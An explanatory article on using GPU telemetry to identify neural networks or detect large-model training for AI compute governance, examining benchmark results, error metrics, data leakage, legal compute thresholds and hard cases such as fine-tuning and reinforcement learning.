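# Closed-set model identification and open-world detection of AI training from GPU telemetry

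## Two questions about the same GPU job

GPU workload classification means identifying what kind of program a graphics processing unit (GPU) is running from measurements such as power draw, memory use and activity, without reading the program's code or data. Cloud companies already do some of this to run their data centres efficiently. Researchers in AI governance want it so that people outside a company can detect when it is training a large AI model, if governments limit such training or require companies to report it.

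Suppose a customer rents eight GPUs from a cloud provider for six hours. The provider cannot see the customer's code, but it has a second-by-second log of how much power the chips drew, how much memory they filled and how busy they were. It also has logs from ten known networks, and could try to identify which of them produced the new log. Or it could try to tell whether the job was large-model training at all.

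The first task is closed-set identification and the second is open-world detection. Both use the same readings and often the same software, and a paper can report 95% on either. But a provider could be very good at the first and close to useless at the second, because in the first it already knows that the answer is on the list, which is most of what it has to find out in the second.

### What the log contains

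A GPU applies the same arithmetic to many numbers at once. Chipmakers first designed GPUs for graphics, but the chips also suit neural networks, which consist mostly of matrix multiplication. In large language models, these multiplications account for over 90% of the arithmetic, according to workload studies cited in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji et al., 2026). Scientific simulations use GPUs for much the same reason, and this is a good part of why AI training is hard to detect.

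Telemetry is the stream of readings that a GPU or its host reports over time. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, use nine readings that NVIDIA's management software provides on every recent card: GPU utilization, memory utilization, memory used, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing in and out over the link to the host computer. They sample each reading once a second, so half a minute of a job produces 270 numbers. A verifier can also measure from outside. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around a GPU's power cables and recorded the current ten million times a second, for five seconds at a time. This method gives one signal instead of nine, but in far finer detail, and it does not rely on the operator's software to report the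 signal.

A job can last for weeks, so classifiers usually work on 5 to 60 second slices of telemetry, called windows. Software reduces each window to a few dozen summary numbers, called features, such as the average power or how regularly the signal repeats.

A neural network is a large set of numbers, called weights, and a recipe for combining them with an input. Each training step has three phases. In the forward pass, the network turns a batch of examples into outputs. In the backward pass, the chip computes how much each weight contributed to the error, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. The optimizer update then changes the weights. Inference, the use of a finished model, needs only the forward pass. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the optimizer update is the clearest sign of training. They expect memory speed to limit the update more than arithmetic does,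 so the chip's activity drops briefly at the end of each step.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, counts a window as training if and only if it contains at least one complete optimizer step, and excludes windows with only part of a step from his detection rates. This definition settles the correct answer even when a step straddles two windows. However, the rhythm that these steps produce in the power signal is not unique to training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), which models a power meter for a whole facility, acknowledges that such a meter detects a periodic schedule and that other loads with a similar cycle will also trigger it.

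A classifier is a program that takes the features of a window and returns a score for each possible answer. It learns its rules from correctly labelled examples. (To avoid confusion, "train" below refers only to networks, and "fit" to classifiers.) Rahman and Tajdari use a random forest of 400 decision trees. Each tree is a chain of yes-or-no tests on the features, and the trees vote on the result. Researchers fit the classifier on part of their labelled recordings and keep the rest as test data. If windows from one job are in both sets, the classifier can score well just by recognising the job. Gargiulo and Kulp hold out all recordings of a given language model together, so that each model in the test data is new to the classifier.

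### The two tasks, stated exactly

Write x for the features of one window. For identification, someone draws up a list of K classes and collects labelled examples of each. The classifier computes K scores, s₁(x) to s_K(x), and returns the class with the highest:

f(x) = the k, from 1 to K, for which s_k(x) is largest.

This rule cannot return "none of these" because it assumes that one of the K classes produced x. If the scores are probabilities, they sum to one, so a job from outside the list has all its probability divided among wrong classes. With ten classes, the highest score must be at least 0.1 and could be as high as 0.99.

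Detection needs a single score and a threshold, τ:

g(x) = "training" if s(x) > τ, and "not training" otherwise.

The formula is simpler, but the categories are much harder to define. "Not training" includes inference, weather models, molecular simulation, film rendering, cryptocurrency mining, idle chips, and programs that have not been written yet. "Training" is also open-ended, since it includes network designs that do not exist yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of monitoring mechanisms, reports that power readings alone cannot separate AI training from climate simulation, molecular dynamics or financial modelling.

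A test can therefore establish more about identification than about detection. For identification, a researcher can make fresh recordings of all K networks, and the measured error should roughly carry over to later jobs if they come from the same list under similar conditions. For detection, nobody can draw a comparable sample of "every other program", so the measured error on non-training jobs depends on which ones the researcher collected as well as on the detector. A test that includes only language-model inference and idle chips can't show whether the detector would work on a fluid-dynamics code.

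The choice of threshold has the same problem. Kimpson picks a fraction α, here 5%, and sets the threshold τ so that 5% of windows from recordings of permitted work score above it. That 5% false-alarm rate holds only for work that resembles those recordings. Raising τ produces fewer false alarms and more misses. Rahman and Tajdari point out that a regulator looking for covert training would want a low τ, while a cloud provider that wants to keep its customers would want a high one. Either can change τ without refitting the classifier.

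An identifier can also serve as a detector if some of its K classes are training and the others are not, because its labels can be merged into "yes" and "no". The accuracy of the merged answer still depends on which classes are on the list. If all K classes are neural networks in training, which is a reasonable design for an identification experiment, the merged answer is "yes" for every job, even a weather forecast.

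A five-second window from one GPU cannot show how long the job will run or how many other GPUs share it, so identifying a large training run requires both a training detector and an estimate of total computation. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) considers the amount of computation but not its type.

### Counting the errors

Suppose that a provider runs a detector over 200 jobs, and that the truth later comes out. The numbers here are invented.

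| | Flagged as training | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-model training | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Anything else | 12 | 178 | 190 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Accuracy is the share of all jobs that the detector classified correctly, 186 of 200 (8 training jobs and 178 others) or 93%. The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of training jobs that it flagged, 8 of 10 or 80%. The miss rate is the other 20%. The false-positive rate is the share of non-training jobs that it flagged, 12 of 190 or about 6.3%. Precision is the share of flagged jobs that were training, 8 of 20 or 40%.

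So a detector with 93% accuracy raised more false alarms than true ones. A detector that never flags anything would score 95%, because it would get 190 of the 200 jobs right. Accuracy is a fair summary for identification, at least when the classes on the list are about equally common, because random guessing among ten networks is then right only 10% of the time. For detection, accuracy doesn't show how many training runs were missed or how many jobs were falsely flagged, which are the two numbers a regulator cares about. Precision changes with the mix of jobs even when the detector stays the same. Training made up 867 of the 1,404 runs in Rahman and Tajdari's collection, and the same detector would have lower precision at a site where training was rarer.

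A false-positive rate also depends on the unit being counted. An hour holds 720 five-second windows, so a false-positive rate of 1% per window means about seven false flags an hour on a GPU with nothing to detect. For continuous monitoring, Kimpson therefore starts an alarm only when 3 of 5 consecutive windows exceed the threshold. He reports the number of false alarms per hour and the share of time spent in false alarm. Neither figure is comparable with a false-positive rate per job.

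### Who needs the second answer

Rules on AI compute apply to an activity, typically training above some amount of computation, and not to other uses of the same chips. A verifier therefore has to decide whether the rule applies to a job, and knowing that the job resembles network 7 more than network 4 does not help much with that. Nobody has yet trained most of the models that such a rule targets, so the verifier cannot have their telemetry on file. Developers may train networks that are not on the verifier's list, either to hide something or because they have a new design. The data centre also runs many jobs that the rule does not cover and that the verifier has never seen.

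Several well-known proposals depend on being able to tell whether a GPU job is AI training, though they would use the answer in different ways. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, would have AI chips save occasional snapshots of the network weights in their memory, which inspectors could later match against the developer's records of the training run. Chips running climate models should be exempt, so the answer determines which chips have to save snapshots. Shavit writes that there is "no straightforward way" to make this distinction. Until someone finds one, he writes, some chips must go without the logging, and the guarantee covers only the chips that their owner allows the verifier to monitor.

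In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty that would ban the largest training runs, put mid-sized ones under supervision and allow inference on existing models so that current AI services can keep running. Chip monitoring therefore "starts with discerning" inference from training. They do not assume that telemetry can do this yet, and would begin with inspectors who have continuing physical access to the chips.

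Newer plans make the same assumption. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, builds on that treaty and hopes for monitoring that separates training from inference without being too invasive. If states do not trust such monitoring, he writes, they could demand full visibility into every workload or, as a last resort, switch the chips off and let rivals check that they are off. In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, as Gan (2026) describes it in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the United States and China would permit training runs only in audited clusters. Enforcing that term would require a way to tell when chips elsewhere are training.

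*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which states would report their large-scale uses of compute and a verifier would check that the reports are true and complete. In one of its six layers of verification, trusted chips check the accuracy of declared work, for example by reproducing it, while power meters or other sensors estimate whether the declared work accounts for all the computing that took place. The verifier would still need to recognise training in any undeclared computing, but this is easier than recognising training in general, as long as the declarations are detailed enough to check.

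*Proving the Negative*, an August 2026 War on the Rocks article on a possible US–China duty to declare large training runs, discusses the 1963 test-ban talks, which are a precedent for the detection problem. The treaty that Moscow and Washington signed that year left out underground nuclear tests, partly because seismologists could not always tell them from earthquakes. Moscow had offered three on-site inspections a year to settle doubtful cases, but Washington wanted seven.

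*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account of how a classifier would fit into ordinary regulation, and assigns the job to cloud providers. It separates "workload classification", which identifies the type of job, from "compute accounting", which measures how much computing the job used. The scheme needs both because one rented cluster could use the same amount of computing on a single huge training run, on many small ones, or on serving a finished model. A provider would first exclude every customer without enough hardware to train a frontier model. It would then ask the remaining few to declare what they were running, test the declarations with a classifier, and investigate where the classifier was unsure. The first step makes classification easier because it removes most of the "anything else" before the classifier runs.

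As evidence that this could work, Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that reached 95% accuracy in telling apart AI workloads across ten network architectures. That figure measures identification from a fixed list, but the plan needs detection. They also caution that the researchers behind such results mostly ran the workloads themselves, on few hardware configurations and with more uniform software and data than real customers would use. They add that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a false positive means reporting a customer to a regulator.

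## Identifying a network from a fixed list

In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022), Tang, Chen and colleagues from MIT and its Lincoln Laboratory set up a public competition in closed-set identification. They released labelled GPU recordings from a working supercomputer and invited other researchers to beat their published best accuracy at naming the neural network behind each recording.

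*Developing a Series of AI Challenges* (Gadepally, Angelides and colleagues, 2022) lists the organisers' aims as lower energy use, better scheduling, better use of resources and the identification of policy violations. A fixed list is a sensible start for the first three, because a supercomputer runs many jobs of the same few kinds and a wrong guess does little harm. Only policy violations are likely to involve programs missing from the list.

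### The recordings

The supercomputer had 224 GPU nodes, each with two NVIDIA V100s, a chip older than any in Rahman and Tajdari's collection. Its monitoring software logged every GPU in every job at 100-millisecond intervals. *The MIT Supercloud Dataset* (Samsi, Weiss and colleagues, 2021) describes the full collection, which covers more than a million jobs. The challenge uses 3,430 of them, which the team created by running well-known networks and labelled by hand.

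These jobs cover ten families of network. Four process images (VGG, ResNet, Inception and U-Net), two process text (BERT and DistilBERT), and four process graphs, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Some families have several variants, which Tang and colleagues count separately, for a total of 26 classes. The jobs are spread very unevenly across these classes. The nine U-Net variants make up about 42% of the jobs, while the rarest graph network has 27 jobs.

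Each example in the challenge is a window of about 60 seconds from one GPU. It holds 540 readings from each of seven sensors: GPU utilization, memory utilization, free memory, used memory, GPU temperature, memory temperature and power draw. The team cut windows from the first minute of each recording, from the middle minute, and from a minute chosen at random, and left out recordings shorter than a minute. They used 80% of the windows to fit classifiers and 20% to test them. The first-minute set had 14,590 windows for fitting and 3,648 for testing.

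### From 3,780 readings to 28

Seven sensors with 540 readings each give 3,780 numbers per window, many of them nearly redundant, since power draw at one moment is usually close to power draw a tenth of a second later. Tang and colleagues reduced them to 28. They put the window in a table M with 540 rows, one per moment, and seven columns, one per sensor, after rescaling the readings so that watts and megabytes were comparable. They then computed the product MᵀM, whose entry for sensors i and j is

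(MᵀM)ᵢⱼ = the sum, over all 540 moments t, of Mₜᵢ × Mₜⱼ.

This is a seven-by-seven table. Its diagonal shows how strongly each sensor varies, and the other entries show which sensors move together. For example, power and utilization have a large positive entry if they rise and fall together. The table is symmetric, so it contains only 7 + 21 = 28 different numbers, which the paper calls variances and covariances. They are variances and covariances only if each column averages zero within the window. The usual rescaling software centres readings across all windows instead. If it was used here, the 28 numbers also reflect each sensor's level, such as how much memory the network filled.

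The sum does not depend on the order of the rows, so shuffling the 540 moments of the rescaled table would give the same 28 numbers. The features therefore contain nothing about the rhythm of training steps. The MIT classifier did well without that rhythm, although it is the main thing several detectors in the governance literature look for.

The classifier was a random forest with 50, 100 or 250 trees, whichever did best in trials on the training data. Using the 28 numbers as features, it named the right network in 93.02% of windows from the middle of jobs, compared with about 4% for random guessing among 26 classes. It scored between 90.0% and 90.9% on randomly placed windows and 81.80% on windows from the start of jobs. Tang and colleagues suggest that the score is lower at the start because many jobs begin by loading and preparing data, which looks much the same for every network. Later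 in 2022, Weiss, McDonald and colleagues reached 95% or more on the same jobs by summarising each whole recording instead of one minute of it (*An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*). This is probably the 95% that Heim and colleagues cite in their plan for cloud providers.

### Why 93% is not a detection result

Tang and colleagues call their labelled data "AI training jobs", and all 26 classes are neural networks in training. The job-start test contains 3,648 windows of training and none of anything else, so it can't be used to calculate a false-positive rate for detecting training.

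Every job in the dataset is a training job, and all 26 of the random forest's labels mean "training". Used as a detector, the random forest would therefore have a detection rate and precision of 100%, because even a wrong label counts as a correct detection. The same is true of every other classifier the team tried, regardless of its accuracy, and of a program that ignores the telemetry and always prints "training".

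| Classifier | Right network, job start | Right network, mid-job | Right about "training" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, 28 covariances | 81.80% | 93.02% | 100% |
| Recurrent neural network (LSTM, smallest version) | 82.57% | 92.09% | 100% |
| Support vector machine, 28 covariances | 67.24% | 73.21% | 100% |
| Recurrent network with convolutions (largest version) | 64.45% | 65.67% | 100% |
| Always prints "training" | – | – | 100% |

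The middle columns differ by almost 30 points, but the last column stays the same. This follows from the labels, and Tang and colleagues never claimed it as a result. Someone who wants to detect training therefore learns nothing from one of these classifiers scoring 93% and another 66%.

The way the forest is fitted gives no reason to think it has learned what training looks like, however well it recognises training jobs. A decision tree keeps the yes-or-no tests that best separate the classes in its data. The networks in all 26 classes update their weights at the end of each step, so testing for an update would not help tell them apart. In a related classifier, XGBoost, Tang and colleagues found that the variance of GPU utilization and the variance of power draw were among the three most useful features. Weather models and film rendering have those variances too, but the fitting process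 never compared their values with a network's.

Every branch of every tree in the fitted forest ends in the name of a network, so the forest names a network even for a job that isn't training one. It might label a fluid-dynamics simulation "Inception4" and a cryptocurrency miner a VGG. The forest is working as designed in both cases, since its task is to pick which of 26 networks a job most resembles.

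*CWD* (2022), a paper on recognising programs in the cloud, reports a classifier that was 93% accurate on the programs it knew. In a small experiment, the researchers then gave it two programs it did not know. It labelled a Bayesian inference program, which does statistical estimation, as "AI-benchmark" every time. It labelled the database MongoDB as the blogging software WordPress 67% of the time and as the database MySQL 33% of the time. These are reasonable guesses about similarity. The researchers suggest that the first pair look alike because both run on Python frameworks, and the WordPress test used a database related to MySQL. But if an inspector had treated "AI-benchmark" as the suspicious class, the false-positive rate on the statistics program would have been 100%, which the inspector could not have predicted from the 93% accuracy figure.

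An operator could try to avoid this by rejecting any job on which the trees disagree too much. The MIT data can't be used to set that threshold, because they contain no jobs that should be rejected. Classifiers also often give high scores to inputs unlike any in their training data.

### Errors that a detector would not care about

The challenge score also penalises mistakes that make no difference to detection. For example, ResNet50 and ResNet50_v1.5 are separate classes, although the second is a revision of the first that shrinks the image at a slightly different point inside some of its blocks. A classifier that confuses them loses accuracy, but a regulator would treat both as the same kind of activity. The same goes for confusing VGG16 with VGG19, or one of the nine U-Nets with another. Of the 26 classes, 20 are variants within the four image families, so many errors could be of this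 kind. Tang and colleagues report overall accuracies but not which classes the forest confused, so it is unclear how many of the missing seven points come from confusing near-identical networks.

The 93% score leaves out false alarms, which could far outnumber the errors it counts, so a detector built the same way could do worse. At a hypothetical site with 100 training jobs and 100 simulations, a classifier might name 93 of the 100 networks correctly but also give every simulation the name of a network. It would then be right about whether a job is training for only 100 of the 200 jobs. Another classifier might have a 27th class for "none of these", put all the simulations in it, and give most of the training jobs the wrong network's name. It would score very badly in the MIT challenge but would be a perfect detector at this site.

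If Tang and colleagues are right that the first minute of a job is often spent loading data, some windows from job starts contain no training step. Kimpson's definition requires at least one complete optimizer update, so these windows would not count as training even though they come from training jobs. They may be the only non-training windows in the collection, but they can't be identified because each label applies to a whole job. Even if they could be, they would show little about simulations or cryptocurrency miners.

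### How the result came to stand for detection

Rahman and Tajdari's 2026 paper shows how easily the two tasks can be confused. In the introduction, they cite the MIT challenge, with one other paper, as showing "the feasibility of distinguishing ML from non-ML computing" when nobody is trying to hide. They later cite the challenge again for the finding that training and inference can be distinguished from work such as cryptocurrency mining and graphics rendering, which they say they replicate. The challenge could not have tested either claim, because its labelled data contain no mining, rendering or inference. Rahman and Tajdari ran such programs themselves, so their own results don't depend on the citation, but the MIT challenge doesn't provide independent support for those results.

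The 93% figure predates the organisers' plans to broaden the challenge beyond training deep networks. Samsi and colleagues planned to add inference and methods other than deep networks, and Tang and colleagues planned to add scientific applications. The figure is easy to misread because the challenge's name includes "workload classification", and an article from MIT invited researchers to identify "the type of job that was run" with 95% accuracy. Both phrases sound as if they cover telling a neural network from a weather model.

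This substitution has happened before in machine learning. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (Swelam, Küken et al., 2026) traced the origins of 128 data sets in the UCR archive, the standard collection for testing time-series classifiers. One set came from a study of whether airway pressure could reveal internal bleeding in pigs, but the archive's task is to identify which of 52 pigs produced the recording. A classifier can excel at this task and still be unable to detect bleeding. The paper found 14 data sets that use the source of a recording as its label in this way. The MIT team wanted to know which network was running, so they made no such substitution themselves, but using their score to judge training detectors has the same effect.

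### Did the test contain the same jobs as the fitting data?

The 93% may be too high even as a measure of identification, depending on how the team divided the data.

A job can run on several GPUs, and each GPU produces its own recording, so the 3,430 jobs yield more than 17,000 recordings, about five per job. When training is split across GPUs, each GPU usually holds a copy of the network and works through its own part of each batch, in step with the others. Their recordings will then be nearly identical, even in the amount of memory used. If some of these recordings go into the fitting data and others into the test data, there is leakage, because the classifier can score well by recognising the job rather than the network.

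It does not take much carelessness. Suppose that software assigns each recording to the test data at random with a chance of one in five, and that a job has m recordings. For a recording that lands in the test data, the chance that at least one of its siblings is in the fitting data is

1 − 0.2^(m−1).

This is 80% with two GPUs, 99.2% with four, and practically certain with eight. Only jobs on a single GPU are safe.

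Tang and colleagues report an 80/20 split but do not say whether they kept the recordings of one job together. Their published counts suggest, but do not prove, that they split individual recordings instead. In all seven data sets, the number of test windows is exactly one fifth of the total, rounded up, which is the count standard software produces when it splits individual recordings. Because a job can have anything from one to many recordings, moving whole jobs would be very unlikely to produce that exact count all seven times.

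The later 95% result has the same problem, though it is somewhat better documented. Weiss and colleagues split 19,481 recordings from the same 3,430 jobs using StratifiedShuffleSplit, a standard tool that keeps class proportions equal in the training and test sets but does not keep related recordings together. The paper mentions no other step that would. The set sizes also match a split by individual recording, with 15,584 for training and the remaining fifth for testing.

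The size of this effect is unknown. The forest might still score 90% on new jobs, or it might score 75%. Tang and colleagues list readings and class labels in the challenge files but no job numbers, so an outsider would have to go back to the parent collection to find out which recordings come from the same job. After that, it would take fairly little work to measure the effect by retraining the same forest with each job's recordings kept entirely in either the training set or the test set.

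Leakage is common enough that it would be generous to assume there is none. Swelam and colleagues audited 128 data sets and found 41 whose test data were not independent of the fitting data. They call this a minimum because 65 sets lacked the information needed to check. In one set on hand movements, where the task is to recognise the type of grasp, the same five people appear in both the fitting and test data.

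Swelam and colleagues point out that the right way to divide the data depends on the question. To test whether a classifier can name the network from a new job, researchers should keep each job whole and include other jobs of the same network in the fitting data. They shouldn't hold out an entire network for this test, because the classifier can't return a name it has never been given. To test detection, they should hold out entire networks and entire non-training programs, so data divided cleanly for the first test are still unsuitable for the second.

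### Six benchmarks at the wall socket

A smaller study from 2021 avoided the leakage problem and still got high accuracy. In *Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures*, Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues measured a server's power draw at the wall socket 200 times a second. They wanted a scheduler that could place jobs where they would use the least energy. The server ran six programs from the NAS benchmarks, a standard set of scientific calculations that includes a Fourier transform and an integer sort. They recorded six runs of each program and used four for fitting and the other two only for testing.

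Their software cut each recording into four-second segments and combined neighbouring segments into groups. For each group, it computed features such as the average power and the strongest frequencies, then copied the label of the most similar group in the fitting data. They report a macro F1-score of 98% for versions of the programs written with OpenMP, one way of dividing work among processor cores. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall for one class, which is low if either is low, and macro F1 is the plain average of F1 over all classes.

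For versions written with MPI, another way of dividing the work, the score was 85%. In that experiment the researchers also varied the number of threads each program used, and accuracy improved when they gave each thread count its own label. A preliminary test distinguished OpenMP programs from MPI programs in general with a score of 88%. The power signal evidently reflects how a program was written and configured as well as what it calculates, so a label such as "training" may not correspond to one recognisable pattern.

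Köhler and colleagues write that they classify from a set of "previously known" workloads and do not try to separate legitimate jobs from illegitimate ones, although the earlier study whose method they adapted did. A wrong label in their scheduler would waste some energy but would not make any program give a wrong result.

As evidence on training detection, their experiment has the opposite limitation to the MIT challenge. None of the six programs trains a neural network, so a detector that always answered "not training" would be right every time, and the miss rate cannot be computed. Their classifier would label a real training job as a Fourier transform, an integer sort or one of the other four programs.

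Pooling the two collections would not produce a fair test, even though it would supply both training and non-training jobs. The training jobs would all have been measured by sensors inside V100 GPUs, and the others at the wall socket of a server using only its CPUs, so a classifier could separate them perfectly by recognising the machine. To measure false alarms and misses together, researchers have to run both kinds of program on the same hardware and keep some programs of each kind out of the data used to fit the classifier.

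## What counts as large-model training

The labels in the MIT challenge are names of networks. A rule on AI compute has to cover models that do not exist yet, so it would define the category by function and total computation instead of by name. A job would belong if it updates a network's weights and the total computation used to do so exceeds the limit.

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty defines a training run by its function, as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", meaning its weights and similar numbers. This covers pre-training, in which a network first learns from a very large data set, and post-training, which is any later change to the weights. It excludes prompting, in which a user only gives a finished model better instructions. The definition covers "gradient-based or other search/learning methods", so it includes improving a network by making small random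 changes to its weights and keeping the ones that help. This method needs only forward passes, so a detector based on backward passes would miss it.

The quantity is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications.

### Limits in law and in proposals

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and this brings extra duties for its developer. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, keeps this threshold. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, which can be before training ends. The Commission also treats training compute above 10^23 FLOP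 as a sign that a model is general-purpose, provided that the model can generate language, or images or video from text.

US Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP until the Trump administration rescinded it in January 2025. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) lists California's SB 53 and New York's A6453A, known as the RAISE Act, among the newer measures that depend on cost or compute. Summaries usually give 10^26 FLOP as the threshold in both.

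Scher and colleagues propose a treaty with lower limits, which they call best guesses. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. It would also ban post-training above 10^23, mainly to stop large modifications of models whose weights are already public. They chose 10^24 because they expect models to become dangerous only above that level, given current algorithms, and because it leaves a buffer in case algorithms improve. That limit is slightly below the training compute of strong models from 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3×10^24.

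*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements and finds that only four give figures. Two of those four would allow training up to 10^27 FLOP, and one of the two, *Keep the Future Human* (2023), would have companies register runs above 10^25 FLOP.

The last two columns of this table show how much hardware each limit represents, assuming each GPU performs 4×10^14 useful operations per second. That is about 40% of the rated speed of an NVIDIA H100, a common data-centre chip.

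| Limit (FLOP) | Where it applies | GPU-days | GPUs needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Monitoring starts, Scher and colleagues | 290 | 3 |
| 10^23 | Post-training ban, Scher and colleagues; EU sign of a general-purpose model | 2,900 | 29 |
| 10^24 | Training ban, Scher and colleagues | 29,000 | 290 |
| 10^25 | EU presumption of systemic risk | 290,000 | 2,900 |
| 10^26 | Executive Order 14110 (rescinded); California and New York, as usually reported | 2.9 million | 29,000 |
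| 10^27 | Training ban, *Keep the Future Human* | 29 million | 290,000 |

Detecting the runs in the top row is a very different task from detecting those in the bottom row. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs a very large data centre, while three GPUs in an office could reach 10^22 FLOP in about 100 days. Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and they estimate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP if they ran at full rated speed. At the 40% used here, they would take 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24.

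### From one window to a total

For the 10^26 row, dividing 10^26 by 4×10^14 gives 2.5×10^11 GPU-seconds, or about 2.9 million GPU-days.

In one minute, a GPU at this speed performs 2.4×10^16 operations, about one four-billionth of 10^26. A one-minute window can therefore show the type of work but not whether the job is over the limit. For that, a verifier has to add up the computation in all the windows that count as training:

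C = the sum, over all GPUs i and windows t, of yᵢₜ × Fᵢₜ.

Here yᵢₜ is 1 if the computation in that window counts towards training and 0 if not, and Fᵢₜ is the number of operations performed in the window. The classifier supplies yᵢₜ, so its mistakes carry over into the total, and there are separate problems with Fᵢₜ.

The Commission lets developers estimate training compute from their hardware as C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of GPUs, L is the time in seconds, H is the rated speed of each GPU and U is the average share of that speed in use. The GPU utilization reading in telemetry measures the share of time in which the chip was running anything at all, which is different from U. If a chip is running 100% of the time but performs only 40% of the arithmetic it is capable of, using this reading as U makes the estimate 2.5 times too high.

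The number of GPU-days needed also depends on the number format. An H100 performs eight-bit operations about twice as fast as sixteen-bit ones, so a developer who trains in eight bits could reach 10^26 operations in about half the GPU-days. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. Scher and colleagues count the actual number of operations or the sixteen-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

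To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and compute them again during the backward pass. The Commission's rule excludes this recomputation. If a developer recomputes everything, the chip performs two forward passes and a backward pass, or four units of work, of which only three count. An estimate based on chip activity would then be a third too high, slightly more than the 30% error that the Commission allows developers.

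The sum must also cover the right GPUs. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured the resources used to build Olmo 3, a family of open language models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. Development used 8.34 million GPU-hours, not counting the generation of training data, but only 1.49 million of those went to the final runs. The rest went to failed runs, experiments and searches for good settings. Much of this was training in the ordinary sense, but the Commission would exclude experiments that improved the model only through what its developers learned. A verifier who added up all the training on the cluster could therefore overstate the GPU-hours of the final runs more than fivefold. Telemetry doesn't show which weights a GPU is updating, so separating the final runs from the experiments requires other evidence, such as the developer's records.

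### Hard cases

**Fine-tuning** is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller and more specialised data set. It has the same forward pass, backward pass and update as pre-training, so a good detector should flag it. Whether a rule covers it depends on facts that telemetry does not contain, so jobs with identical telemetry can be treated differently. For example, a firm might use 10^24 FLOP to fine-tune another company's model that was trained with 2×10^25. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a firm that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. This firm used 5%, so it would not take on those duties. If the original developer had done the same work, the 10^24 would count towards its total. Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, the job would be illegal because it uses ten times the post-training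 limit. *Keep the Future Human* would add the original training to the fine-tuning, for a total of 2.1×10^25.

**Adapter training** is a form of fine-tuning that takes less computation. The developer freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, which changes the telemetry in two ways. In ordinary training, the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and half of it goes to computing how to change each weight. Adapter training skips that half for the frozen weights, so its backward pass takes only about as much computation as the forward pass. The optimizer update also shrinks, because it changes only the added weights. Gargiulo and Kulp found that update to be the clearest sign of training, so adapter training should be harder to recognise than full fine-tuning. Scher and colleagues' definition includes adapter training because it still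 optimizes parameters. Few such jobs would reach their limit of 10^23 FLOP, though, since a job on a 70-billion-weight model would have to process about 360 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) to do so.

**Reinforcement learning** is harder to classify, because most of the computation can be inference. The model writes many answers to a problem, software scores them, and the optimizer then changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. For Olmo 3, some GPUs generated the answers and others updated the weights. In the reasoning version of the 32-billion-weight model, the GPUs generating answers used 87% of the energy spent on post-training specific to that version. Morrison and colleagues describe the work of these GPUs as functionally identical to running a model for users.

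The GPUs that generated answers drew about 600 watts each, while those that updated the weights drew only 130 to 220 watts because they spent about three quarters of their time waiting for new answers. A verifier who associates high power with training would therefore suspect the wrong machines.

Scher and colleagues list reinforcement learning as training, and the Commission counts the computation used to produce non-public synthetic data, so a rule would presumably count the computation used to generate answers during reinforcement learning. But Kimpson counts a window as training only if it contains a complete optimizer step, and windows from the GPUs that generate answers contain none. A detector could therefore label every window correctly by his definition and still omit most of the job's computation from the total. To include it, the verifier would have to know that these GPUs and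 the ones that update the weights belong to the same job. If the verifier can see network traffic, regular transfers of new weights to the generating GPUs might reveal the connection.

The total is still difficult to estimate. Post-training of the 32-billion-weight reasoning model took about 97,000 GPU-hours. At 4×10^14 operations per second, that is 1.4×10^23 FLOP, which is over Scher and colleagues' post-training limit. An estimate from the model's size is much lower. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, and the trainer processed 18.7 billion tokens, so the updates took about 3.6×10^21 FLOP. Generating a similar number of tokens, at two operations per weight, adds 1.2×10^21. The total is about 5×10^21, which is below even the treaty's monitoring threshold. This estimate is rough because it omits the small preference-tuning stage and any answers that the developers discarded.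 The nearly thirtyfold gap between the estimates is still mostly because GPUs perform far fewer than 4×10^14 operations per second while they generate text one token at a time or wait for it.

How much this matters depends on how much of a model's training is reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning took about 17% of GPU-hours across the whole Olmo 3 project, again excluding separate data generation. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) studied how best to split a fixed compute budget between pre-training and reinforcement learning. For a model with only 20 million weights, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew, but larger models could gain more from further pre-training. Neither result gives the share at the leading AI companies. Morrison and colleagues expect the share to grow because models increasingly produce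 long chains of reasoning and use tools.

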